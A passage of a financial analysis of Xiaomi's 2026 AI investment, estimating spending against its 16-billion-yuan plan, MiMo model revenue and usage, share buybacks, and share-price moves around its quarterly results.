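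Xiaomi's cash payments make the first row look even less plausible. In the first half, the whole company paid about 3.6 billion yuan for property, plant and equipment, which includes factories and shops as well as servers. Half of the first row's 5 billion yuan would have been about 70% of that total. Xiaomi may have bought more servers later in the year, or received some before paying for them. Capital spending on cars, AI and new ventures had risen by 59% between the first and second quarters.

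Xiaomi had spent an estimated 10 to 13 billion yuan on AI by the end of September. This assumes that AI accounted for 30 to 35% of research spending and between a third and two-thirds of the capital spending on cars, AI and new ventures. Three-quarters of the planned 16 billion yuan is 12 billion, which is within that range, so the plan looks achievable on these assumptions.

The estimate depends on applying the 30% share to all nine months, as Yang does. Some Chinese summaries apply it only to the third quarter. If they are right, only 2.8 billion yuan of AI research is certain, and the total for the year is much less certain.

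Xiaomi's finance chief, Lin Shiwei, told analysts on 24 November that the company would invest 16 billion yuan in AI this year and that the spending was proceeding steadily as planned (东方财富网, *小米CFO林世伟：小米AI相关收入持续增加 今年160亿元AI投入正稳健落地*, 2026). The accounts are consistent with his statement, and a finance chief has good reason to be careful about such a claim with five weeks of the year left. Lin said 16 billion, while Lei had promised *more* than 16 billion in March. Lin may only have been using shorthand, but his figure gives no sign that Xiaomi expected to spend far more than the target.

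### Revenue from AI

Lin also told analysts that AI revenue and use of MiMo through Xiaomi's paid service were both still rising. He gave no revenue figure and said the AI business was still in a phase of heavy investment.

Xiaomi's accounts set a rough upper limit on MiMo's revenue. The company reports it together with car servicing and accessories, and the combined total was 1.0 billion yuan in the second quarter, about 0.36 billion more than a year earlier. Xiaomi had only small, freely available language models in the spring of 2025, so MiMo's revenue then was probably close to zero. Car servicing revenue also grew during the year, so MiMo probably earned less than 0.36 billion yuan (about 0.3% of Xiaomi's revenue) in the quarter.

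Usage data also suggest that the business is small. MiMo-V2.5 was the most used model on OpenRouter in the week of 20–26 July, processing 10.5 trillion tokens, about seven times Hunter Alpha's total by 19 March. That traffic would be worth about $4.6 million, or roughly 30 million yuan, at the September input price for Xiaomi's flagship with no discount for repeated text. Most of it was probably worth less, because MiMo-V2.5 is cheaper than the flagship and agents repeat a lot of text.

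The combined line grew to about 1.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, based on revenue figures from 杨 and iNews24. Even if all of the increase came from MiMo, the model business would have earned far less than it cost. By the earlier estimate, Xiaomi would need about 6.6 billion yuan of extra profit a year to recover the 60 billion, while MiMo's annualized revenue in the second quarter was below 1.5 billion.

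Most of the return would therefore have to come from products. Lin pointed to the Xiaomi 18 Fold, a phone that runs a MiMo model on the device, and to the new voice assistant. If such features persuade people to buy a more expensive phone, the benefit appears in phone revenue, not AI revenue. The average price of a Xiaomi phone rose by about 40% in the year to the third quarter, but the company was selling far fewer cheap phones, which raises the average even if AI has no effect.

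### The share price after March

Xiaomi's shares closed at HK$33.20 on Friday 20 March and traded at HK$33 a week later. In between, on 24 March, Xiaomi reported its 2025 results and Lu confirmed the AI budget. Neither the weak fourth quarter nor the spending plan moved the price much.

The larger fall came later, and Xiaomi's own purchases help to date it. From 1 January to 22 May the company bought back about 250.5 million shares for HK$8.4 billion. By 13 August the totals were 377.5 million shares and HK$11.7 billion. It therefore bought about 127 million shares for HK$3.3 billion between those dates, at an average of

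3,300 / 127 ≈ HK$26 each.

This is an average over nearly three months, and rounding in the totals could move it by almost a dollar either way. Still, it shows that most of the decline from March happened before Xiaomi published its second-quarter results on 18 August. The shares kept falling after the company authorised another HK$20 billion of buybacks on 26 May.

Xiaomi's second-quarter adjusted profit was 6.22 billion yuan, below the 6.6 billion analysts had forecast, and revenue also fell short, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi profit drops 37pc to 14b yuan in H1* (2026). In the third quarter, net profit was 3.88 billion yuan, again below the expected 4.97 billion, although revenue was slightly above the forecast, according to Dow Jones' *Xiaomi Profit Drops Amid Weaker Revenue Across Businesses* (2026).

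Faisal (2026) reported in *Xiaomi's Profit Falls 57% as Memory Costs Squeeze Phones and EV Sales Slide* that the shares closed 3.7% lower at HK$26.50 on 24 November, the day of the third-quarter results. The Chinese technology site DoNews published the figures at 5:52 p.m., after the Hong Kong exchange had closed, so the fall could not have been a reaction to the results. Some investors may have sold because they expected bad news.

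The November price was 20% below the close on 20 March and 27% below the close on the day of Lei's post. It was 32% below the close of HK$38.86 a year earlier, on 19 November 2025 (Xu, 2025, *Xiaomi Falls Even as Third-Quarter Profit Surges 130%, Car Business Turns Profitable*). The March price targets of HK$41 from Goldman Sachs and HK$47.16 from CMB International now looked far too high, mostly because of weak profits that had little to do with AI.

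On the November call, Lu defended the spending, saying that high memory prices were squeezing operating profit but had not changed Xiaomi's commitment to investing in its future. He said the company would keep increasing its investment in AI chips and robots. He also suggested that robots could one day be a bigger industry than cars, the *National Business Daily* reported. This argument is difficult for shareholders because the costs were already in the accounts, while income from robots was years away and depended on a market that barely existed.

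Adjusted profit for the first nine months was 48% lower than a year earlier, a much steeper fall than the 20% drop in the shares since 20 March. Weak profits alone could explain the drop in the shares, so it does not show that investors had turned against the AI plan. Investors were apparently still counting on a recovery.
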